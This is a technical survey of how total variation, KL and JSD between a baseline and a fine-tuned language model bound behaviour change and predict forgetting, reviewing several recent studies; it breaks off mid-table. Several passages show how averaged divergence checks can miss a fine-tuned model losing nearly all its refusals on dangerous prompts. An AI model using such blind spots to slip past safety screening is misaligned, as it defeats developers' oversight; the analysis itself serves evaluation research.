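The total variation distance between two models' answers limits how far their behaviour can differ, whereas distances between weights or activations do not. KL and JSD set similar limits, but only on an average over the prompts measured, and for answers of ordinary length these limits are usually too loose to rule out any difference in behaviour.

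### What a small divergence guarantees

Let p(y) and q(y) be the probabilities that the baseline and fine-tuned models give to a whole answer y, and let f(y) be the answer's score, from 0 to 1. For example, f could be 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. The change in the average score is

Σ f(y) · (q(y) − p(y))

Fine-tuning makes some answers more likely, and their total gain in probability equals the total variation (TV). The other answers lose the same amount. If scores range from 0 to 1, the average score rises most when every answer that gained probability scores 1 and every answer that lost it scores 0, and that rise equals TV. The same reasoning applies to a fall, so the average score can change by at most TV.

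KL and JSD limit TV in turn:

1. Put the answers that gained probability in one group and the rest in another. If the first group has probability a in the baseline model and b in the fine-tuned one, then b − a = TV. Merging answers into groups cannot increase KL, so KL(p || q) is at least the KL between (a, 1 − a) and (b, 1 − b).
2. Subtract 2(b − a)² from this two-group KL. The result is 0 when b = a, and its slope as b changes is (b − a) · (1/(b(1 − b)) − 4). Since b(1 − b) is never more than 1/4, the second factor is never negative, and the result cannot fall below 0 as b moves away from a. Therefore KL ≥ 2 TV², or TV ≤ √(KL/2). This is Pinsker's inequality.
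3. The midpoint m has a total variation of TV/2 from both p and q. By step 2, KL(p || m) and KL(q || m) are each at least 2(TV/2)² = TV²/2. JSD is their average, so TV ≤ √(2 · JSD).

In the earlier example, where the probabilities of "yes" and "no" went from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), TV is 0.30. The upper bound on TV is 0.34 from the forward KL and 0.36 from JSD.

Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, prove a looser version for KL(fine-tuned || baseline). Their limit is √(2 · KL), twice the limit from Pinsker's inequality, because they allow the score to change by twice the total variation. With a KL of 0.02 nats, their limit is 20 percentage points and Pinsker's is 10. They use the theorem to justify predicting forgetting from KL, but even a limit of 10 points is as consistent with no change as with a change of 9. The theorem also requires KL to be measured on the same prompts as behaviour,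 but their experiment measured KL on prompts from the new task and forgetting on other tasks, so the theorem can't explain the correlation they found.

For real fine-tuned models, the limit soon stops being informative. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) reports a median KL of 0.40 bits per byte across 66 pairs of base and fine-tuned models, or about 0.28 nats per character of English text. At that rate, KL reaches 2 nats after about seven characters, and the limit then allows the score to change by up to 100 points.

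A limit on the absolute change also protects poorly against rare behaviours. If the probability of a dangerous answer rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, JSD is only about 0.0003 nats, although the behaviour is now a thousand times as common.

### Two models that JSD ranks the wrong way round

Suppose a developer compares only the first token of each reply. Model A gives the same probabilities as the baseline model on 99% of prompts. On the other 1%, the baseline model always begins with "Sorry" and model A always begins with "Sure". The two models have no possible first token in common on those prompts, so the JSD there is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, and the mean over all prompts is 0.01 · 0.693 = 0.0069 nats.

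Model B changes every prompt, but only swaps two harmless openings. The baseline model begins with "Certainly" 90% of the time and "Yes" 10% of the time, and model B does the reverse. The midpoint is 50% each, so

JSD = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368 nats

That is about 53 times the figure for model A, even though the answers that follow are the same. If model A's 1% are the dangerous prompts, it has gone from refusing all of them to complying with all of them, and a developer who tests only the model with the higher JSD would miss this change.

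The mean over prompts hides model A's change because there are 99 unchanged prompts for each changed one. The choice of prompts matters just as much, since model A's JSD is 0 on a test set with no dangerous prompts and 0.693 on a set with only dangerous prompts.

Model B scores high because JSD treats all tokens as equally different, whatever they mean. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, prove that grouping tokens into broader answers can never increase JSD or total variation. For total variation, this is because gains and losses within a group cancel. If "Certainly" and "Yes" both count as agreeing to help, model B's JSD falls to 0. A divergence between tokens is therefore an upper limit on the change in meaning, which can be far smaller.

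In one test, Qamar and colleagues compared the language model Teuken-7B with a 4-bit copy on questions about everyday physical tasks. The original answered 68.9% correctly and the copy 68.7%. Only 4.84% of answers switched between right and wrong, but the total variation between the two models' next-token distributions was 0.560. Total variation ignores what tokens mean, which may explain part of that gap. But Qamar and colleagues measured total variation at the end of the prompt and accuracy from the likelihood of complete candidate answers, so the two results are measures of somewhat different things.

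JSD's upper limit hides further differences. Suppose that the baseline model always says "no". If the fine-tuned model says it 1% of the time, JSD is 0.665 nats, and if it says it one time in a million, JSD is 0.693. The forward KL is 4.6 nats in the first case and 13.8 in the second. JSD therefore can't distinguish a model that occasionally keeps its old behaviour from one that has practically lost it. (Qamar and colleagues use base-2 logarithms, which put the upper limit at 1, so their values need multiplying by 0.693 to compare with those in nats.)

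Like the other distances, JSD has no sign. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) contrasts it with the difference in a particular token's log-probability, whose sign shows the direction of the change.

### From single tokens to whole answers

The limits above apply to whole answers, but researchers measure divergence one token at a time. For KL, the two are easy to connect. A model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for each token, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. If P and Q are the distributions over whole answers, and pₜ and qₜ are those for token t, then

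KL(P || Q) = Σₜ E[ KL(pₜ || qₜ) ]

where E averages over the text before token t, as written by the model that P describes. This is the chain rule.

Ordinary JSD doesn't add up in this way. If two models never choose the same first token or the same second token, JSD is 0.693 nats at each position, a total of 1.386, but JSD between the two-token answers can't exceed 0.693. A developer therefore can't multiply an average token JSD by the length of an answer and use the result in the limit √(2 · JSD). *Sparse but Critical* derives a valid sum using a modified JSD that weights the models by how likely each was to have written the text so far. Once only one of them could have written it, later positions add nothing to the sum.

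An average over tokens can also hide a large change in the one token that decides the rest of the answer. Suppose every answer has 200 tokens and starts with either "Sorry" or "Sure". Fine-tuning raises the probability of "Sure" from 0.1 to 0.9 and leaves the probabilities at every later position unchanged, given the text so far. JSD is 0.368 nats at the first token and 0 at the other 199, so the average is only 0.0018 nats, even though the share of answers that comply has risen from 10% to 90%.

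The result also depends on the source of the text on which the developer scores both models. By the chain rule, forward KL requires answers from the baseline model and reverse KL requires answers from the fine-tuned one. Suppose fine-tuning also makes the instructions after "Sure" more dangerous. If the baseline model almost always refuses, its answers will rarely reach those instructions, and encyclopedia articles are unlikely to reach them either. Answers from the fine-tuned model would reach them often, but would miss differences in answers that only the baseline model gives.

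### The few tokens that RL changes

In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen team tested how differences at single tokens affect complete answers. They compared their main baseline model, Qwen2.5-32B, with two versions trained using other researchers' RL methods, DAPO and SimpleRL. Both methods reward correct answers, but SimpleRL sets a tighter limit on how far the model can move. The main tests were the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, with 32 sampled answers to each problem.

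On the RL models' own answers to AIME 2024, JSD was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Average JSD was highest near the start of an answer, lower in the middle and slightly higher again at the end.

These figures count only the most likely tokens at each position, those that together made up 70% of the probability. This can hide a real difference. For example, if the top token's probability falls from 95% to 75%, it is the only token kept in both cases, so JSD is 0. But the pattern was much the same with estimates of the full distributions, and it also appeared in Mistral-Small-24B, Qwen3-8B and a smaller Qwen mathematics model.

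SFT changed far more positions. In an SFT version of Qwen2.5-32B, a larger share of positions had high JSD, and JSD was higher throughout its answers. The model was trained on 42,000 examples distilled from DeepSeek-R1, another company's reasoning model, so the comparison doesn't completely separate the effect of SFT from the effect of imitating a different model.

To find out whether the few changed positions mattered, the team mixed the two models while they wrote:

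1. One model writes the answer. At each token, a program calculates JSD between the two models' probabilities.
2. If JSD exceeds a threshold, between 0.03 and 0.1 in the Qwen2.5-32B tests, the other model chooses that token.
3. After a fixed number of such choices, the first model finishes the answer alone.

The table shows how many tokens had to change for the first model to reach roughly the other model's accuracy. It leaves out cases where both models picked the same token.

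| Test | RL method | Model writing the answer | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Baseline | 38 (3.86%) | 8.23% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | RL | 29 (5%) | 25.52% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Baseline | 280 (7.8%) | 8.23% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | RL | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Baseline | 13 (1.53%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
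| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | RL | 31 (4.73%) | 12.71% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Baseline | 230 (6.47%) | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | RL | 181 (9.89%) | 32% | under 4.5% |

Swapping in 13 tokens from the SimpleRL model raised the baseline model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 5.3% to over 14%, above the SimpleRL model's own 12.71%. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, and even the first few had a measurable effect.

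Part of this result follows from the design, because if the RL model chose the token at every position where the two models differed, the mixture would be the RL model. The important finding is how few of the RL model's choices were needed. This is strong evidence that a low average JSD can go with a large change in performance, at least after RL on mathematics. The swaps did not include the SFT model, and the team didn't test refusal or honesty.

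Most of the replacement tokens looked reasonable, and a reader might often have considered them interchangeable with the originals. At positions where JSD exceeded 0.1, the RL model's top-ranked token was among the baseline model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. A token that looks like a harmless synonym, as in model B, can still lead to a different solution, and the only way to find out is to let the model continue from it.

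A training experiment had less clear results. During RL, it gave extra weight either to positions where the probabilities were already changing quickly or to those where they were changing little. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 42.48% with ordinary DAPO, 45.05% with the first weighting and 44.92% with the second. The two weightings performed almost equally, so the experiment does not support concentrating on the positions that change most. However, it measured change using KL from the previous training step, not JSD from the baseline model.

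### Tests of JSD as a predictor

These experiments show where behaviour changed within a few models, but not whether behaviour changes more in models with a higher JSD. No published study appears to correlate JSD from the baseline with a separate behaviour score across a large set of fine-tuned language models. The DAPO model had both more changed positions and a larger gain in accuracy than the SimpleRL model, which fits the claim about ranking, but two models are too few to establish it.

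*Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (Milano and Marocco, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. Milano and Marocco used SFT to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct to choose depressive or paranoid reactions to everyday situations, with 1,000 examples for each condition. The training answers were only option numbers, so they contained no gloomy or suspicious language. Other copies of the models were trained to choose healthy reactions.

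Milano and Marocco then calculated JSD and KL between the healthy and unhealthy copies' next-token distributions after unfinished sentences. Some sentences were psychological, such as "I feel", and others were factual, such as "The capital of France is". Comparing the two kinds can show whether the training changed the model in general or mainly how it describes itself and other people. Milano and Marocco also gave the models clinical questionnaires for depression and paranoia, and added up the probability on the more severe answers.

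The unhealthy copies gave more probability to negative and threatening continuations, and both the divergences and the questionnaires showed the change. This shows that JSD can detect a shift that spreads beyond the training task, but two models and two conditions provide only four comparisons, too few to show that a larger JSD means a larger shift. The divergence is also between two fine-tuned models, not between a fine-tuned model and its baseline. And since the questionnaire scores are themselves next-token probabilities, they are a less independent outcome than sampled complete answers would be.

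Compressed models provide more data, although compression is a different case from fine-tuning. Qamar and colleagues compared five models on four tests, each at full precision and at five levels of compression. JSD and total variation generally rose with stronger compression, while accuracy sometimes changed erratically. They conclude that divergence is a useful addition to accuracy for measuring how faithful a compressed model is to the original, but caution that it doesn't directly establish correctness or safety.

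*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to finding a safe threshold. It added increasing amounts of noise to six models and tested their reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, programming and ability to retrieve information from text. Accuracy held steady while KL stayed below 0.01, then fell roughly linearly as KL rose.

A developer can't simply adopt this threshold for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can change a few kinds of answer and leave the rest alone, whereas noise isn't aimed at any particular behaviour. Suppose that on one prompt in a thousand, the first token is a refusal 99% of the time, and fine-tuning reduces this to 1%. The forward KL is 4.5 nats on that prompt but averages 0.0045 over all prompts if the others don't change. This model passes the threshold despite having lost nearly all its refusals.

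Most fine-tuned models would fail the threshold anyway. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* reports a median of 0.40 bits per byte between fine-tuned models and their base models. At four characters per token, that is about 1.1 nats per token, on the order of a hundred times the threshold. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different texts. The same study found a median of 0.95 bits per byte between random pairs of models of the same type, so a typical fine-tuned model is a little under half as far from its base model as two such models typically are from each other.

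### Ways to improve the measure

Several changes would help with models A and B, though each fixes only part of the problem:

| Measure on the first token | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean JSD over all prompts | 0.0069 | 0.368 |
| 99.5th percentile over all prompts | 0.693 | 0.368 |
| Mean JSD on dangerous prompts only | 0.693 | 0.368 |
| Mean JSD on dangerous prompts, openings grouped by meaning | 0.693 | 0 |

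An upper percentile is the easiest change to make, because it requires no new data. It may also be more sensitive, since the 95th and 99th percentiles of token JSD grew faster than the lower ones when the Qwen team tracked the smaller mathematics model through DAPO training. When the team trained the same model with a tighter limit on each update, fewer positions changed, but JSD was higher at the most changed ones. Ranking the two versions by the share of changed positions could therefore give a different order from ranking them by an upper percentile. Nobody appears to have tested which ranking agrees better with behaviour.

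The right percentile depends on how rare the change is. If model A had changed on one prompt in a thousand, the 99.5th percentile would be 0. In the example with 200-token answers, the decisive first token makes up 0.5% of positions, so the 99th percentile misses it too. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, calculates both the mean and the maximum JSD over the positions in a text. The maximum would include the first token, but it tends to rise with the amount of text, and a harmless change of wording raises it just as much.

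Targeted prompts avoid the dilution if the developer knows which behaviours are at risk. Separate averages for medical questions, dangerous requests and ordinary conversation are more informative than one combined average. Comparing outputs this way still takes less work than a full behaviour test because it needs no grading, and for a first-token comparison the models don't have to write any answers. The comparison can't detect a change on a kind of prompt that the developer didn't include.

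Comparing sampled answers by meaning deals with model B. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) did this for a single model under different prompts. They asked for film recommendations after conversations with and without hints about the user's race, gender or age. They measured how much the recommendations changed using the cosine between numerical summaries of the films' plots. They also counted how many of the five films a second model associated with a stereotype of the user's group. They needed both measures because a list can change a great deal without becoming more stereotyped.

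The same approach would work with answers from a baseline and a fine-tuned model. It should compare complete answers, because grouping tokens by meaning could discard the choices that mattered in the Qwen team's experiment. It also needs many samples. With 100 answers from each model and a refusal rate near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so a 5-point change would be indistinguishable from sampling noise.

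The more closely the groups match the behaviour of interest, the less useful the divergence is as a separate predictor. If the developer sorts answers into "refuses" and "complies", the total variation on a given prompt equals the size of the change in the refusal rate. Calculating it requires generating and grading answers from both models, which is the test the distance was supposed to replace.

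## KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Of all the side effects of fine-tuning, forgetting is the one that researchers have predicted most successfully from a distance. Shenfeld and colleagues claim that a developer can estimate how much a model has forgotten without testing any of its old abilities. It is enough to average the forward KL over prompts from the new task:

distance = average over new-task prompts x of KL( baseline(· | x) || fine-tuned(· | x) )

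Earlier researchers linked forgetting to changes in a model's outputs on its old tasks. A general-purpose model has too many old tasks for anyone to measure these changes fully, but a developer always has prompts from the new task.

### Experiments on language models

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math problems, chemistry questions or using software tools. For each task, they trained dozens of models with either SFT or GRPO, using the same prompts but varying the learning rate and other settings. GRPO rewarded correct answers and included no penalty for moving away from the baseline model. The researchers measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on six benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming.

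The RL models improved at the new task while their benchmark scores barely changed. SFT models with the same accuracy on the new task had forgotten much more, especially after training on mathematics. When the researchers repeated the chemistry SFT runs on larger models, with 7 and 14 billion weights, high accuracy on chemistry still came with substantial forgetting.

RL differs from SFT in two ways that could explain this: the model writes its own training answers, and it also learns from wrong ones. To separate the two, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions:

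| Method | Who writes the answers | Learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model itself | Yes |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The model itself | No |
| SimPO | Other models | Yes |
| SFT | Another model | No |

Models trained with GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce forgot less than those trained with SimPO and SFT, and reached the same accuracy on chemistry with a much smaller KL divergence from the baseline model. Learning from wrong answers made little difference.

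A quadratic curve relating KL to forgetting in the language models had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the scatter to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. Whatever its source, the scatter limits how precisely a developer can estimate forgetting from KL. If forgetting varied between models with a standard deviation of 10 points, the curve's errors would still have a standard deviation of about 5.4 points. The curve was also fitted to these same models, so its R² doesn't show how well it would predict forgetting in new ones.

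### The toy experiment

RL on language models is expensive and hard to run to completion, so Shenfeld and colleagues also ran a much smaller test. They trained a three-layer network on 500 handwritten digits and 500 pictures of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset. For the digits, any label with the right parity counted as correct, so an even digit could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then fine-tuned the network on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothing.

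Because several labels are correct, two networks can be equally accurate and differ greatly in KL. Suppose that for an image of an even digit, the baseline network gives each even label a probability of 0.18 and each odd label 0.02. The table shows two ways to reach 99% accuracy:

| | Baseline | Spread over all even labels | Concentrated on 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label 0 | 0.18 | 0.198 | 0.982 |
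| Each of 2, 4, 6 and 8 | 0.18 | 0.198 | 0.002 |
| Each odd label | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Forward KL from baseline (nats) | 0 | 0.14 | 3.16 |

One version of SFT in the experiment trained the network to label every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, which pushes it towards the last column. Another version used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. RL rewarded any label with the right parity, so the network could keep using every label that met that condition.

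The experiments covered 15 learning rates, two schedules and one or two passes through the data, with checkpoints taken during training, which gave about 500 results per method. Forgetting followed a single curve for SFT and RL when plotted against forward KL, with an R² of 0.96. Many of these points come from the same training runs, where KL and forgetting would both tend to grow with time. More persuasively, the two versions of SFT had different trade-offs between accuracy and forgetting but the same relation between KL and forgetting.

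Shenfeld and colleagues then tested whether labels chosen for low KL would reduce forgetting. They calculated "oracle" labels, which are always correct but otherwise as close as possible to the baseline network's probabilities. This means removing the wrong labels and keeping the right ones in their original proportions. In the example above, each even label would get 0.2. SFT on oracle labels caused less forgetting than RL at the same accuracy. SFT on labels produced by an RL-trained network matched RL.

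These results are stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the labels and forgetting changed as predicted. The results also show that SFT doesn't have to cause more forgetting than RL. They don't prove that KL itself causes forgetting, since labels close to the network's existing outputs also require smaller changes inside it. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain the mechanism.

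### How KL compares with other distances

The same toy experiment provides the only broad comparison of KL with other distances. Each R² is for a quadratic curve that predicts forgetting on the clothing pictures:

| Distance from the baseline network | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Output probabilities, L2 | 0.56 |
| Weights, L1 | 0.34 |
| Weights, L2 weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
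| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Activations, L1 | 0.52 |
| Activations, L2 | 0.55 |

L1 is the sum of the absolute differences, L2 is the Euclidean distance, and the spectral norm is the largest factor by which the change in a weight matrix can stretch an input. The output distances all use images from the new task.

These figures come from a network with ten possible outputs, and none of them applies directly to a language model. The table also omits cosine similarity and JSD. The L1 and L2 scores for activations don't show how well cosine similarity would predict forgetting, because L1 and L2, unlike cosine similarity, depend on vector length.

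JSD might predict forgetting less well than forward KL. It has an upper limit, so it would miss most of any forgetting that continues after the old outputs have become rare. This is an inference from the formulas, and nobody appears to have tested it.

Fisher-weighted distance scored only 0.58, even though Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the Fisher information on the old task, where this distance approximates KL for small updates. Fine-tuning may have moved the weights too far for the approximation to hold.

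The researchers gave no R² for the share of weights changed or the rank of the update, because these hardly differed between methods. RL seemed to change few weights only because the weights were rounded to 16 bits. When they were stored in 32 bits, performance stayed the same but RL no longer changed only a few weights. This supports the suspicion that rounding explains part of the conflict between earlier studies.

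One internal measure did separate SFT from RL in the language models. It was a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of texts that are near neighbours in both the baseline and the fine-tuned model. On Wikipedia paragraphs, similarity to the baseline was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT, in models with similar accuracy on the new task. This comparison doesn't show how well the measure would rank models trained with the same method.

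### A weaker correlation in other models

*Retaining by Doing* tested the claim on two other small models. It trained each model on one of three tasks, which were following instructions, MMLU, and Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. It then measured the average drop in accuracy on the remaining tasks, which included mathematics and two safety tests. The correlation between KL divergence and this drop was 0.52, well below what the toy experiment would suggest.

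There were three training methods. SFT used answers from a much larger Llama model, Self-SFT used the baseline model's own correct answers, and GRPO was the RL method. The table gives the drop in percentage points, followed by the forward KL:

| Model and training task | GRPO | Self-SFT | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, instructions | 1.6 / 2.6 | 6.9 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 61.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 0.3 / 4.1 | 34.6 / 39.3 | 28.9 / 48.4 |
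| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | −0.6 / 70.6 | 25.3 / 796.7 | 24.2 / 1,254.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, instructions | 0.6 / 1.5 | 3.0 / 25.0 | 6.2 / 47.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, MMLU | 0.5 / 0.4 | 14.0 / 3.0 | 11.9 / 9.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 0.9 / 34.9 | 19.5 / 896.1 | 29.5 / 846.6 |

Some pairs of runs contradict the claim, with more forgetting at the lower KL. Qwen lost 14.0 points after Self-SFT on MMLU, where the KL was 3.0, but only 0.9 points after GRPO on Countdown, where the KL was 34.9.

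That comparison is not entirely fair, because the KL values are probably totals over whole answers. *Retaining by Doing* gives no unit, but an average of 1,254.7 nats per token would mean that the fine-tuned model had practically ruled out the tokens the baseline normally uses. If the values are totals, longer answers produce higher ones. Totals of 34.9 over 349 tokens and 3.0 over 30 tokens both average 0.1 nats per token. The lost points are not quite comparable either, because the remaining tasks depend on which task the model trained on.

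Comparing only models trained on the same task avoids most of these problems. The correlations calculated from the table are then much higher, at 0.75 for instructions and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown. Each is based on only six models, but they suggest that pooling different tasks weakened the overall result.

Even so, most of the agreement between KL and forgetting comes from the large gap between GRPO and the two kinds of SFT. In four of the six comparisons between SFT and Self-SFT on the same model and task, the method with the higher KL forgot less, though in one case the difference was only about a point. The relationship also clearly reverses in a comparison of two models trained on MMLU. Llama with GRPO had a KL of 4.1 and lost 0.3 points, while Qwen with Self-SFT had a KL of 3.0 and lost 14.0.

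The Self-SFT runs are also a rough test of whether the oracle labels would work in a language model. Self-SFT draws five answers per prompt from the baseline model and discards the wrong ones. As with the oracle labels, the remaining answers occur in roughly the same proportions relative to each other as in the baseline model. Yet Llama lost 34.6 points after Self-SFT on MMLU, more than it lost after training on another model's answers.

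Sampling is a likely reason. The toy network had five correct labels for each image, but a language model can word a correct answer in far more ways. Training repeatedly on at most five of them may teach the model those wordings and reduce its usual variety. The KL of 39.3 measured in that run, compared with 4.1 for GRPO, fits this explanation. So does another result from *Retaining by Doing*, in which models trained on their own answers, regenerated at the start of each pass through the data, forgot little or nothing.

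### Similar drift, different forgetting

In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, Nie (2026) expected the drift in a model's answers to explain forgetting, but found that it did not. Nie trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base on GSM8K, then tested it on part of MMLU and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Nie measured retention as the fine-tuned model's score divided by the baseline's, averaged over the two tests.

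In on-policy distillation, the fine-tuned model begins an answer and a second model, the teacher, shows how to continue it. Nie used the mildly and the harshly trained SFT models as teachers:

| Training | Drift | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Mild SFT | 0.00956 | 1.00 |
| Harsh SFT | 0.01093 | 0.83 |
| Distillation from the mild SFT model | 0.01470 | 0.98 |
| Distillation from the harsh SFT model | 0.01092 | 0.95 |
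| RL | 0.01098 | 0.99 |

Across the five runs, the rank correlation between drift and forgetting was only 0.2. Harsh SFT and distillation from the resulting model had almost exactly the same drift, but retention was 0.83 for one and 0.95 for the other. The model with the most drift kept 98% of its performance.

This is weak evidence against KL as a predictor, because Nie didn't measure KL. The drift score is the maximum mean discrepancy between two collections of texts, calculated here from features that described only their wording. Two models can use similar words and still give quite different probabilities to the right answer. The study is also small, with one model of 0.6 billion weights and one run per method. It does show that a measure can compare models' outputs and still predict forgetting poorly.

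### KL on the old tasks

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, object that KL on the new task is the wrong quantity. They argue that a model forgets because its behaviour changes on old tasks, so the relevant KL is the one on old prompts, with text written by the old model. By the same reasoning that links KL to behaviour through total variation, they prove that

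change in average score on the old task ≤ B · √(H · KL / 2)

where B is the range of possible scores, H is the maximum answer length in tokens and KL is the average per token. For scores from 0 to 1 and answers of up to 1,000 tokens, a KL of 0.0001 per token limits the change to 22 points. No such limit follows from KL on the new task. Luo and colleagues accept it as a substitute only when the old and new tasks are similar enough.

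They trained Qwen3-VL models, which process both images and text, on five tasks in sequence: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets that the models were unlikely to have seen before. The table compares average accuracy measured immediately after training on each task with average accuracy at the end of the sequence, for the model with 4 billion weights:

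| Method | Just after each task | After all five | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.77 | 40.30 | 22.47 |
| GRPO | 59.34 | 48.46 | 10.88 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty on the new task | 58.67 | 52.15 | 6.52 |
| GSPO, another RL method | 70.07 | 55.93 | 14.14 |
| CPO, their own method | 69.73 | 67.32 | 2.41 |

RL can cause forgetting, although it caused less than SFT did. Luo and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty on the new task limits learning without reliably improving retention across model sizes. In this model, however, GRPO lost 6.5 points with the penalty and 10.9 without it, so the penalty appears to have reduced forgetting.

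They also say that Shenfeld and colleagues credit RL's advantage partly to the KL penalty, but the RL runs behind the main results had no penalty. The claim is about the finished model's KL, which can be low even when training includes no penalty.

CPO limits changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, using that movement as an easily computed substitute for Fisher information. It led to a much lower KL on the old tasks than GSPO did, and to less forgetting. This agrees with Luo and colleagues' argument, but a comparison of two methods can't establish how closely KL and forgetting are related. They also don't test whether KL on the old tasks predicts forgetting better than KL on the new one.

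Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report evidence against KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT, then trained the resulting model further with RL. The RL model had a larger forward KL than the SFT model on tests of old abilities, but it had forgotten less.

This is consistent with the bound, which only limits how much a score can change. A model may word its answers differently and still get them right. But it shows that KL on old prompts can also rank two models in the wrong order. Like activation drift on old tasks, this measure requires prompts for every ability at risk.

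### Two explanations of forgetting

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, study a simplified model in which every output belongs either to old behaviour, with weight β, or to new behaviour, with weight 1 − β. They ask how β changes during training, using an idea that *Retaining by Doing* had explored in simulations.

SFT on new examples alone minimises KL(new data || model). If old and new outputs don't overlap, this equals

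ln( 1 / (1 − β) ) + a term that does not depend on β

The logarithm is 1.39 when β is 0.75, 0.69 when β is 0.5, and 0 when β is 0. Training therefore pushes β towards 0, even if the model already represents both behaviours perfectly. The old behaviour disappears because the training data contain no examples of it. If a share λ of the training examples comes from the old behaviour, β settles at λ instead.

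For RL, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan minimise KL(model || target), where the target gives old behaviour a weight of α. The part that depends on the weights is

β · ln(β/α) + (1 − β) · ln( (1 − β)/(1 − α) )

which is lowest when β = α, so the old behaviour survives. Training can also distort the old behaviour itself, but only to the extent that old and new outputs overlap. For the bell-shaped distributions they analyse, this effect shrinks exponentially as the two move apart.

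The analysis shows how SFT can erase an ability that the model still represents correctly. Its result for RL depends heavily on the chosen target, which already includes the old behaviour. The models that Shenfeld and colleagues trained with RL had no such target, only a reward for correct answers, and still forgot little. The simplified model also has no prompts, so old and new behaviour always compete for the same probability. A language model, by contrast, can change its answers to chemistry questions without changing its answers to programming questions.

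Its "forward" and "reverse" KL also compare the model being trained with its data or target, not with the baseline model. A result that forward-KL training causes forgetting is therefore compatible with the finding that a small forward KL from the baseline goes with little forgetting.

Rojas Nunez and colleagues look for an explanation inside the network. They ask whether RL preserves more of the model's circuits, meaning the sets of components that together produce a behaviour. To find the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) involved in answering chemistry questions, they:

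1. Wrote pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as the molecule or the order of the answer options.
2. Replaced the activations of some heads on one prompt with those from the other.
3. Searched for a small set of heads whose replacement made the other prompt's answer more likely.

The baseline model's circuit contained 297 heads, or 51.6% of the total. The RL model's circuit included about 68% of these and the SFT model's about 52%. Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest that RL causes less forgetting because it reuses existing circuits, while SFT concentrates the new task in fewer heads.

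Chance accounts for much of this overlap. The SFT model's circuit contained 46.0% of all heads, so a random set of the same size would include about 46% of the baseline's circuit. The RL model's circuit contained 51.4%. The SFT overlap is only about 6 points above chance, and the RL overlap about 17 points. The SFT overlap could be this close to chance because SFT rebuilt the circuit almost completely, or because the search finds rather different heads each time. Repeating the search on the baseline model would help show which explanation is right.

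The circuits are also for chemistry questions, the new task, so their preservation doesn't directly explain why abilities such as programming or common sense survived. The study is mainly a reason to look beyond outputs, since one of its two models had a larger KL divergence but seemed to have changed less internally.

### When KL tracks forgetting

The evidence is strongest when the new task, the baseline model and the test of forgetting all stay the same. The toy experiment met these conditions because it used one network, one new task and one old task. Its curve shows how much performance on the clothing task fell at a given KL on digits, but the curve may differ for another pair of tasks. Two updates that produce the same KL, each measured on its own new task, may affect old abilities very differently.

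A developer can therefore use KL to choose among checkpoints or training settings for one task, but will need to measure forgetting in some of those models to learn how much a given KL predicts. When answers vary in length, the developer should also consistently use either total KL per answer or average KL per token.

The direction of KL mattered little in the toy, where forward KL scored 0.96 and reverse KL 0.93. It could matter more when an old behaviour nearly vanishes. Suppose that the baseline gives old behaviour a weight of 0.75 and fine-tuning reduces it:

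| Remaining weight of old behaviour | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.89 | 1.32 |
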